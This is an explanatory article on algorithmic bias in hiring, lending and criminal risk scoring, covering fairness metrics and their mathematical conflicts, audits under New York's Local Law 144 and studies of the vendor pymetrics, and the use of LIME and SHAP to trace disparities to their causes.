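# Explainable AI, continuous auditing and diverse training data as remedies for algorithmic bias

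## How algorithms come to discriminate, and how a disparity is measured

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference, unfair by some stated standard, in how an algorithm treats groups of people. Employers, lenders, hospitals and welfare agencies use algorithms to sort people, and many of these algorithms are predictive models. Developers fit a statistical model to records of past cases, linking the facts on file about each person to a later outcome, such as a repaid loan, and then apply the model to new people. Such a model can be accurate on average and still serve one group badly. In 2018 it emerged that an internal hiring tool at Amazon had discriminated against female applicants. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated résumé screening with language models and found significant gender and racial discrimination in some of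 the systems, especially against Black men.

The literature often proposes three remedies for algorithmic bias. Explanation methods are techniques for stating why a model gave an output, or which inputs it depends on, so that a reviewer can look for the input behind a disparity. Continuous auditing measures disparities repeatedly for as long as a system is in use, whereas a single bias audit measures them once. Data diversification means adding, collecting, reweighting or generating training examples so that the data represent each group better. *Bias in AI systems* describes better training data as a foundational strategy. The health care literature gives more attention to oversight. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (Rebocho, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 documents, of which 20 dealt with continuous monitoring, 17 with audits and 8 with how well the data represent patients.

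Whether any of these helps depends on where the bias came from, and on which number is supposed to change.

### Four sources of bias

The simplest source of algorithmic discrimination is training data with too few examples of a group. Developers usually fit a model by minimizing its average error over the training records, and errors on a small group barely affect that average. For example, dementia trials and research cohorts generally over-represent majority populations, as *Solving the 'Goldilocks problem' in dementia clinical trials with multimodal AI* points out. A model fitted to their data may therefore perform poorly on other patients, including those from ethnic groups with a raised risk of the disease.

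More data does not correct label bias. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and label bias is an error in that record that differs between groups. Courts in the United States, for example, use risk scores meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the available data show only who came to the attention of the police. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites federal figures showing that law enforcement agencies cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often than equally active offenders from another, a model fitted to arrests will overstate the first group's risk relative to the second's.

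A proxy is an input that is not itself a protected attribute (a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination) but carries information about one. In models that predict high-risk pregnancies, the number of clinic visits or the type of insurance can be a proxy, and *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* warns that poor access to care may then be mistaken for a biological risk. Because of proxies, deleting the protected attribute from the data often fails to prevent discrimination. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of credit scoring, where a model can refuse creditworthy minority applicants because the training data still reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A developer could remove a postcode column, but some proxies are not stored in a column of their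 own. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes a study showing that deep-learning models can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray with high accuracy, although their developers had neither programmed nor expected this.

Bias can also enter through the way people use a model's output. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants read five résumés and picked three candidates for interview, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with ones that favoured neither group, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Those with a low opinion of the recommendations were sometimes still influenced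 by them. Each round lasted four minutes and nobody's job depended on the result, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to what professional recruiters would do. But the study is evidence against the assumption that human reviewers will catch a biased model's mistakes, and it means that an audit of the model alone can miss part of the harm or misjudge its size.

### Measuring a disparity

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes or errors between groups, whether or not it is unfair or unlawful. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker treats someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group. An employer can defend a neutral rule by showing that it is related to the job, but this defence does not excuse disparate treatment.

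Disparate impact is the more natural charge against a model that never receives the protected attribute, and showing it requires comparing rates between groups. An invented lender, for example, has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 600 would repay a loan, and 500 from group B, of whom 200 would repay. In both groups, its model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

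| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Would repay (base rate) | 600 (60%) | 200 (40%) |
| Approved, and would repay | 480 | 160 |
| Approved, and would not repay | 80 | 60 |
| All approvals (selection rate) | 560 (56%) | 220 (44%) |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Predictive value | 85.7% | 72.7% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome, here 56% and 44%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B, this is 0.44 / 0.56, or 0.786.

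In employment, US agencies have long compared this ratio with a threshold, known as the four-fifths rule. Under guidelines on employee selection that date from 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Title VII and AI* (2023), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work, discussed how existing law might apply to AI selection tools. The future of the guidelines is in doubt. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, and that the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. The ratio is still widely used, and analysts can also apply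 it to loans.

The lender narrowly fails this test. Four more approvals among group B's 500 applicants would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8, though this would change little for the group as a whole. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. If the lender had received only 25 applications from each group and approved 14 and 11, the rates would be the same, but the disparity would be a difference of three approvals, which chance could easily produce. Ferrara objects that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Dividing people by race, sex and age at once makes small samples more of a problem because it leaves fewer people in each group. But a broad racial category can hide a community that a model serves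 much worse than the rest.

Checking whether decisions were right requires data on outcomes, which the selection rate leaves out. The true positive rate is the lender's approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is its approval rate among those who would not. Both rates are equal across the two groups, so by these measures the lender has treated them alike. For example, an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in either group.

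Predictive value groups people by the lender's decision rather than by whether they repay. It is the share of approved borrowers who repay, which is 480 of 560 (85.7%) in group A and 160 of 220 (72.7%) in group B. Approval is therefore a weaker sign of repayment in group B. Among rejected applicants, 120 of 440 (27.3%) in group A would have repaid, compared with 40 of 280 (14.3%) in group B.

So people can judge the same set of decisions in three ways. Members of group B can object that they get loans less often than members of group A. The lender can answer that it makes each type of error at the same rate in both groups. And someone from group A might complain that a refusal is more likely to be a mistake in their group, as though its members had to meet a higher standard.

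### Why the measures conflict

The model's quality is not to blame for this, or at any rate not in a way that ordinary improvement would cure. The cause lies in the base rates, the shares of each group who would repay, which are 60% and 40%. Chouldechova derived the relation that ties the measures together. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for predictive value. Then

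FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula follows from counting borrowers. Multiplying p by TPR and the size of the group gives the number of good borrowers approved. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of bad borrowers approved, and dividing the result by the number of people who would not repay gives the false positive rate. For group A the formula gives 1.5 × 0.167 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group B 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.2, as expected. If two groups have different p but the same PPV, they cannot match on both error rates, except in degenerate cases such as a model that makes no false approvals.

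Suppose the lender wants approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in both groups, which requires a predictive value of 85.7% in group B. If it keeps approving 80% of the group's good borrowers, it must cut the false positive rate there from 20% to 8.9%. Total approvals in group B then fall to about 187, the selection rate to 37%, and the impact ratio to 0.67, further below four-fifths than before. The lender can't reach 85.7% with the false positive rate still at 20%, because the 60 bad loans would have to be matched by 360 good ones, and only 200 people in group B would repay.

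Equalizing selection rates also has drawbacks. To approve 56% of group B, the lender must make 280 approvals, 60 more than it has made. If its model cannot rank the rejected applicants any further and the lender picks the 60 at random, about nine will repay and 51 will default. The false positive rate in group B rises to 37% and the predictive value drops to 60%. More applicants get the loans they wanted, but the defaults can hurt borrowers as well as the lender.

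Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups requires, for example, that about 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay in each group. Balance for the positive class requires that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who would not. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

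A few lines of algebra show why. Calibration implies that the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let g be the average score of those who would repay and d the average score of those who would not. The balance conditions require g and d to be the same in both groups. Then pg + (1 − p)d = p, which rearranges to d/(1 − g) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side is 1.5 for group A and 0.667 for group B. This is a contradiction unless g is 1 and d is 0, in which case the model makes no mistakes and dividing by 1 − g is not allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires coming close to one of the two special cases. Their theorem applies whether the scores come from loan officers or software.

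The argument that prompted both papers concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Here a "positive" is a high-risk score, which is bad for the person who gets it. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both races. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded rate of reoffending was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, and if a rating is equally predictive for both groups, a gap that size makes their error rates unequal.

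The errors could still cause harm. If a court gives everyone rated high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average penalty among people who would not reoffend differs between the races by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. Criminal history did not explain the whole gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge. But equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive value equal would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend. Chouldechova suggested that, at least in some cases, it may be better to equalise the error rates and let predictive value differ.

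A claim to have "removed bias" from a system is meaningless unless it specifies the measure. No measure is mathematically the right one, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to choose. The choice depends on who is harmed by each kind of mistake. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to jobs and university places, where law or policy may call for them, but hard to justify for predictions of crime. For lending, there is a case for using the true positive rate, since a person who would repay but is refused has the clearest grievance. A regulator worried about over-indebtedness, however, might reasonably look first at false positives.

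Differing base rates also limit what a gap in any of these measures can prove. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor, built on data that represent every group properly, will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. A gap in error rates is a reason to look for a cause, but neither a gap nor equal rates can establish whether the model is sound.

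All the lender's figures also depend on knowing who would repay. In practice, it sees repayment only among the people it approved, and even those records may be biased. Suppose its staff write off late payers from group B sooner than late payers from group A, so that 40 of the 300 people in group B recorded as defaulters would in fact have repaid. If the model treats those 40 like the other recorded defaulters, it approves eight and rejects 32. The real true positive rate in group B is then 168 out of 240, or 70%, but an audit against the records still shows 80% for both groups. Pfohl and colleagues note that errors of this kind are undetectable from the observed data unless the analyst already knows how the bias arose.

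## Auditing a system in use

A bias audit applies these measures to the decisions of one system. The auditor chooses a decision to examine, the groups to compare and the unit of analysis, which might be one job, one employer or all of a vendor's clients together, and obtains data on outcomes. The auditor then computes rates and impact ratios, tests whether chance could explain the gaps, and works out how much missing records could change the results. Audits of hiring tools usually rely on selection rates, because calculating error rates requires knowing which applicants would have done the job well.

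Much of the public evidence about audits comes from New York City. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months.

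### The decision and the groups

Hiring involves a series of decisions, and an audit of one can miss a disparity that arises at another. Suppose a model recommends half the applicants in each of two groups, and recruiters then interview 60% of the recommended applicants from one group and 40% from the other. The model's impact ratio is 1, but the interview rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, which draws on their work at the auditing firm Eticas, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) liken judging a system by its model's metrics to judging a finished dish by one ingredient. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules do not settle whether an audit must cover the tool alone or the whole process around it.

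The law requires figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. Auditors may also leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop this exemption because it excludes groups such as Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the analysis. They have a point, although a ratio based on a handful of applicants mostly reflects chance. Auditors could at least publish the counts so that others could combine them over several years.

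### What the auditor can see

At the lowest level of access, an auditor receives only the system's outputs, in a list of past decisions with each person's score and group. The auditor can compute an impact ratio from this list but cannot test the system on new cases. The company under audit also supplies the list. To discourage false reporting, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems and run them again with the developers to check that the data match the system in use.

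An auditor with access to the model can submit invented applications and observe the scores. Computer scientists call this black-box access because the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Submitting two applications that differ in one detail, such as a language the applicant speaks, would show whether that detail affects the score. The auditor can run such tests before the system makes any real decisions. Some companies might also disclose the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Cen and Alur compare black-box access with crash-testing a car, and access to the weights with inspecting every component as well.

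Company records include the training data, the source code and documents describing how developers built the model. An auditor can use them to learn whether a group was scarce in the data, or what the developers were trying to achieve, which matters where liability depends on intent. But records are weak evidence of how a model behaves, because the same data and training procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Cen and Alur therefore regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, which may also need other kinds of access. They also note that black-box access does not expose trade secrets and that the same test can work on many different systems.

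Their argument holds for what a model does with a given input. An impact ratio, however, also depends on who applies. An auditor who can query the model but has no data on real applicants must guess who they are, and a wrong guess can change the ratio. New York's law does not specify what access an auditor must have, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the published audits typically did not report what access the auditor had.

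### The unit of analysis

Vendors often supply many employers, and each employer may fill many kinds of job. Pooling all the decisions gives the auditor a larger sample but can hide disparities that run in opposite directions. In this invented example, a tool screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.5 |
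| Drivers | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled rates for men and women are exactly equal. A woman rejected for a clerk's job does not benefit when the same tool favours women who apply for driving jobs.

Pooling applications across jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool selects 80% of clerk applicants and 40% of driver applicants from each group. If group A sends 150 applications for the clerk's job and 50 for the driver's, and group B does the reverse, the tool selects 70% of group A and 50% of group B. The pooled ratio of selection rates is 0.71, although the ratio within each job is 1.

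US guidelines on employee selection apply the comparison job by job, which avoids both errors but makes the samples smaller. If an employer has 40 applicants for each of 20 jobs, an auditor may be unable to tell a real disparity from chance in any single job.

### Cut-offs and chance

A selection rate is simple to compute when a tool outputs yes or no, but many tools output a score, and employers choose their own cut-off. For these tools, New York's rules define a "scoring rate" as the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the ratio between groups' selection rates may be very different from the ratio between their scoring rates.

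*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) uses two groups to demonstrate the problem. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 6 in one and 14 in the other. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio at the median is 1. With a cut-off of 60, however, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second pass, a ratio of 0.2. The researchers, who work at the auditing company Holistic AI, also compared the two methods using data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company whose cut-off was 50 out of 100. They tested ten models, once by gender and once by ethnicity. In 3 of the 20 comparisons, a ratio fell below 0.8 at the company's real cut-off but the median method did not flag a problem. An auditor who knows the cut-off should use it, and one who does not can report the ratios at several possible cut-offs.

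To judge whether chance could explain a gap, auditors commonly use a two-sample z-test. Let s₁ and s₂ be the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and s the selection rate of both groups together. Then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

If the tool treats the groups alike, z will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. For the lender in the previous section, z is 4.4, so chance is a very poor explanation. If only 25 people had applied from each group, the same approval rates would have given a z of 0.85.

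A low z does not establish that the lender is fair. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a trial, in which the starting assumption determines who bears the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair until the data show otherwise, a company with few applicants will usually pass. If the company had to prove that its ratio exceeds 0.8, having only 50 applications would make that harder. New York's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify which test to use.

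### Two studies of one vendor

The choice of unit determined the result of the largest independent study of a hiring vendor, pymetrics. The company screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random profiles in its database. The model then labels each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses the company's records of 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

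With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratio for Asian applicants was 0.91. No group's ratio was close to the four-fifths threshold, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier published similarly reassuring aggregate results. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, excluding those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

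| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to the positions in the corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

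Even if no position treated Black applicants differently, 772 tests at the usual 5% level would produce around 39 false alarms. To correct for this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the m results from lowest to highest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large). It finds the last rank k where the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every result up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5% or less. The correction removed most of the apparent disparities against Hispanic applicants but left 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The uncorrected counts may still be useful to an agency deciding whom to investigate, since an investigation can rule out false alarms later.

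Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of all Black applicants applied to at least one of them. A tenth of positions account for a quarter of applications partly because a disparity is easier to detect where more people apply. Even so, if these positions had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. Disparities by sex alone were rare, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

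The data on race have a serious gap, since 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total harm, because they could not count applicants of unknown race or test positions with too few applicants whose race was known. This is a good argument about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, depending on whether people who withheld their race fared differently from those who gave it.

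Disparities on this scale are surprising because pymetrics builds its models to pass the four-fifths rule. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) stated that it proactively debiases each of its algorithms. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A data scientist searches for the combination of game features that gives the most predictive and least biased model, then tests the model on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each protected group. The selection rate of the least selected group must be at least 0.8 times that of the most selected group at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles. If no model passes, pymetrics asks the client for different examples of successful employees or abandons the attempt.

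Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. pymetrics funded the work through a grant to Northeastern University, which it paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the eight people who wrote the published account worked for the company, but the Northeastern team kept control of the methods and results. The team received the source code as a blank template and seven completed projects, one of them with its full data. They confirmed that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that the models did not take race or sex as an input. They also tried to get a biased model past the tests by feeding in manipulated data about employees, and failed. Nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from skipping the tests, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague.

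The two studies are compatible because they looked at different things. Wilson and colleagues could see the code and the vendor's test data, but they audited only the checks before deployment. pymetrics said it kept testing its models against real applicants after deployment, but the audit did not cover that testing. It also did not cover combinations of race and sex, or whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. Bommasani and colleagues had the results for real applicants but could not see how pymetrics had developed each model.

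A model can pass a test on a balanced set of past players and still fail on the applicants for a particular job. If it scored 0.82 in testing, a small difference between the two populations would be enough to make it fail. This could plausibly explain the gap between the studies, but neither team compared the populations. Together, the studies do show that correct debiasing code doesn't guarantee a small disparity in use.

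Bommasani and colleagues also found a pattern that group ratios do not show. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, a higher rate than independent decisions would produce. To find out whether these people had merely chosen the wrong jobs, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which is a form of black-box access. All 939 people for whom they obtained results were recommended by at least 52 models. But an applicant would have to try about 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

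### Missing data

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and dropping them from the calculation amounts to assuming that they resemble everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues propose calculating how far the answer could move. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom k were successful, and x further applicants did not state their group. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between two bounds:

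k/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (k + x)/(n + x)

The lower bound assumes that all the unknown applicants were unsuccessful, and the upper bound that all of them succeeded. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants of unknown group in addition to the 1,500 it can classify. Group B's approval rate, 220 out of 500, could then be as low as 220/600 (36.7%) or as high as 320/600 (53.3%). Group A's rate is 56%, so the impact ratio lies between 0.65 and 0.95. The reported ratio of 0.786 appeared to fail narrowly, but with a sixteenth of the records incomplete, the true ratio could be well below the pass mark or well above it.

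An auditor can often narrow this range, because a company usually knows what it decided about people whose group is unknown. If the lender approved 50 of the 100 and refused the other 50, group B's rate is lowest, at 220/550 or 40%, when all the refused applicants belong to it and none of the approved ones do. The opposite case gives the highest rate, 270/550 or 49.1%. The range is about half as wide, though it still includes the 44.8% that group B needs to reach four-fifths of group A's rate. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report results for applicants whose group is unknown.

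Auditors could also infer an applicant's missing race or sex from other details. New York's rules forbid auditors to use inferred data, according to Cen and Alur. The ban keeps wrong guesses out of the figures, but it can leave an auditor with too few usable records, even in a large dataset.

### What published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues found the 116 New York audits in 44 reports on the websites of 31 employers and vendors. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the researchers could not identify the source in the remaining 9%. Some auditors produced test data by generating applicants' scores at random. Random scores are unrelated to the tool or to anyone's race, so the ratios will be close to 1 in any large sample, however biased the tool is. In another case,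 the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Even when an audit used real records, readers often could not tell whether they came from the employer's own applicants. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer can publish the result even if few or none of the applicants were its own. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports from different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, and think they probably came from the same underlying analyses. In 62% of audits, they could not identify the job for which the employer used the tool. Audits like these would not reveal the disparities that cancelled each other out in the pymetrics data.

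Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit that covers every combination of sex and race contains many ratios, some based on few people, and a few will be low by chance, so a low ratio does not by itself show that a tool discriminates. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. Among the sets of results by race, or by race and sex together, that included a low ratio, 41% had a non-white group below four-fifths of the white rate. The other 59% had no clear pattern, as one would expect if chance played a large part.

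The audits also showed signs of carelessness or confusion. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was greater than 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. Most of these audits came from one firm, which had combined its data in a way that sometimes made it divide by a different group's rate.

Missing data affected most of the results. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. When Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure rests on the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being measured, which cannot be true of every group at once. If the unknown applicants instead divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share falls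 to 28%. The researchers doubt that either assumption is realistic. Both percentages reflect the uncertainty caused by missing data and are not estimates of how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

Vendors did not always report this uncertainty. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not say how many applicants were in any group. One auditor gave passes even to tools for which the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed a tool.

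### Cause and justification

An audit of outcomes, even a flawless one with complete data for a single job, does not show what caused a disparity. Suppose a pymetrics model recommends Black applicants for one position at 70% of the rate for white applicants. This impact ratio of 0.7 could have at least three causes. The employees whom the client chose as examples may have been mostly white and may have played the games in a distinctive way. One game may produce different scores for Black and white applicants for reasons unrelated to the work. Or the applicants may differ in some ability that the job requires. The client could address the first problem by choosing other examples and the second by dropping the game, but neither step would be the right response to a real difference in ability.

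An auditor also cannot tell from the ratio whether a disparity is justified. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but whether the selection method is job-related is a separate question. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. They also could not determine whether another model would have served the employer equally well with a smaller disparity. Their results therefore provide strong evidence of adverse impact but little evidence about whether any employer broke the law.

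A ratio that passes the four-fifths rule is just as ambiguous. A tool that picked the strongest applicants from one group and chose at random from the other could select equal shares of both while denying good candidates in the second group a fair assessment. To detect this, an auditor would need to know how people performed after they were hired.

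## Tracing a disparity to its cause with explanation methods

When an audit finds a disparity, explanation methods can help narrow down the cause. They link the model's output to particular inputs, or to something inside the model, and a reviewer can then question the role these play.

Researchers have hoped for much more than this. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 papers and sorted their claims into seven types. According to these papers, explanations can:

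- help to achieve fairness in some general sense
- let people report whether a model is fair by a formal measure
- let people find the sources of unfairness
- let people reduce unfairness
- help people judge for themselves whether a model is fair
- make people see decisions as fairer
- let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice

Many of the claims about explanation methods were vague about which method would help, whom it would help, and by which standard of fairness. The most general claim is easy to refute, because an auditor can compute selection rates and error rates without explaining anything, and a model that everyone understands can still treat people unfairly. The claim that explanations can help find the source of a bias is more plausible, but it holds only for some kinds of bias, and each technique misses different things.

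### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples refuses an applicant. To explain the refusal with LIME, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Generate several thousand variations on the application by randomly changing inputs such as income, debts and postcode.
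2. Run the lender's model on every variation and record the scores.
3. Give each variation a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles the real application.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs.

If f is the lender's model, w(x′) the weight of a variation x′, and g the simple model, the last step chooses the g that minimizes

Σ w(x′) × (f(x′) − g(x′))²

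plus a penalty for using many inputs. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A large negative coefficient for a postcode means that living there lowers the scores of applicants who otherwise look much like this one.

For text, the software deletes words instead of changing numbers. If deleting the name of a women's football club raises a résumé's score, the reviewer has found an input that lowers some women's scores and isn't obviously relevant to the job.

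LIME requires only black-box access, so an outside auditor can use it. It can expose a model that uses a protected attribute directly, or a proxy that has a column of its own. It is less effective at exposing a proxy spread over dozens of inputs, because each input's coefficient may be too small to notice. The analyst also has to decide how quickly the weights fall with distance, and a different choice can give different coefficients. LIME also changes inputs independently, which creates some impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's scores for them affect the explanation.

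### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and the average score. In the version that Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) use in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, the analyst first computes v(T) for every set of inputs T. This is the model's average score when the inputs in T have the applicant's values and the remaining inputs take values from other people's records. With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

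φᵢ = Σ [v(T with i added) − v(T)] / (n × C(n − 1, |T|))

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out i, |T| is the number of inputs in T, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size.

Suppose the lender's model uses only income and postcode and approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. For the refused applicant, the average scores are as follows.

| Inputs with the applicant's values | Average score |
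|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| Income | 0.60 |
| Postcode | 0.30 |
| Income and postcode | 0.40 |

Adding income first raises the score by 0.08, from 0.52 to 0.60. Adding it after the postcode raises the score by 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.40. With two inputs, both orders have equal weight, so income contributes the average, (0.08 + 0.10)/2, or +0.09. The postcode lowers the score by 0.22 if added first and by 0.20 if added second, so it contributes −0.21. The two contributions add up to −0.12, the difference between the average score of 0.52 and the applicant's 0.40. Relative to the average, the applicant's income raised the score, but the postcode lowered it by more.

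Computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. In a model with 20 inputs, each input has 524,288 sets T, so the software usually estimates the contributions from a sample or uses the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

### Comparing attributions across groups

An analyst can learn little about a disparity from one refusal. To explain a gap between groups, the analyst can average each input's SHAP values within each group. Suppose the lender's scores average 0.56 in group A and 0.44 in group B.

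| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of all applicants | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Average contribution of income | +0.01 | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| Average contribution of postcode | +0.03 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Average score in the group | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Both groups start from the same overall average, so the differences in contributions must add up to the gap in scores. The postcode accounts for 0.09 of the 0.12 gap, or three-quarters. This comparison is more informative than ranking inputs by overall importance, because an input can have a large effect on individual scores and still affect both groups equally. But it explains only the gap in average scores, and the lender's selection rates depend on who scores above 0.5, so an analyst should also look at applicants close to that cut-off.

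A large contribution from the postcode may mean that it is a proxy for group membership, but does not prove it. The postcode might reflect the legacy of redlining, or the closure of a large local employer, which made it harder for people of every group to repay. The SHAP values could be identical in both cases. One useful check is whether the postcode still predicts repayment among applicants of the same group with similar finances. If it doesn't, it was probably standing in for the group. If it does, the lender has a better argument for using it, though a regulator could still ask whether another model would predict as well with a smaller disparity.

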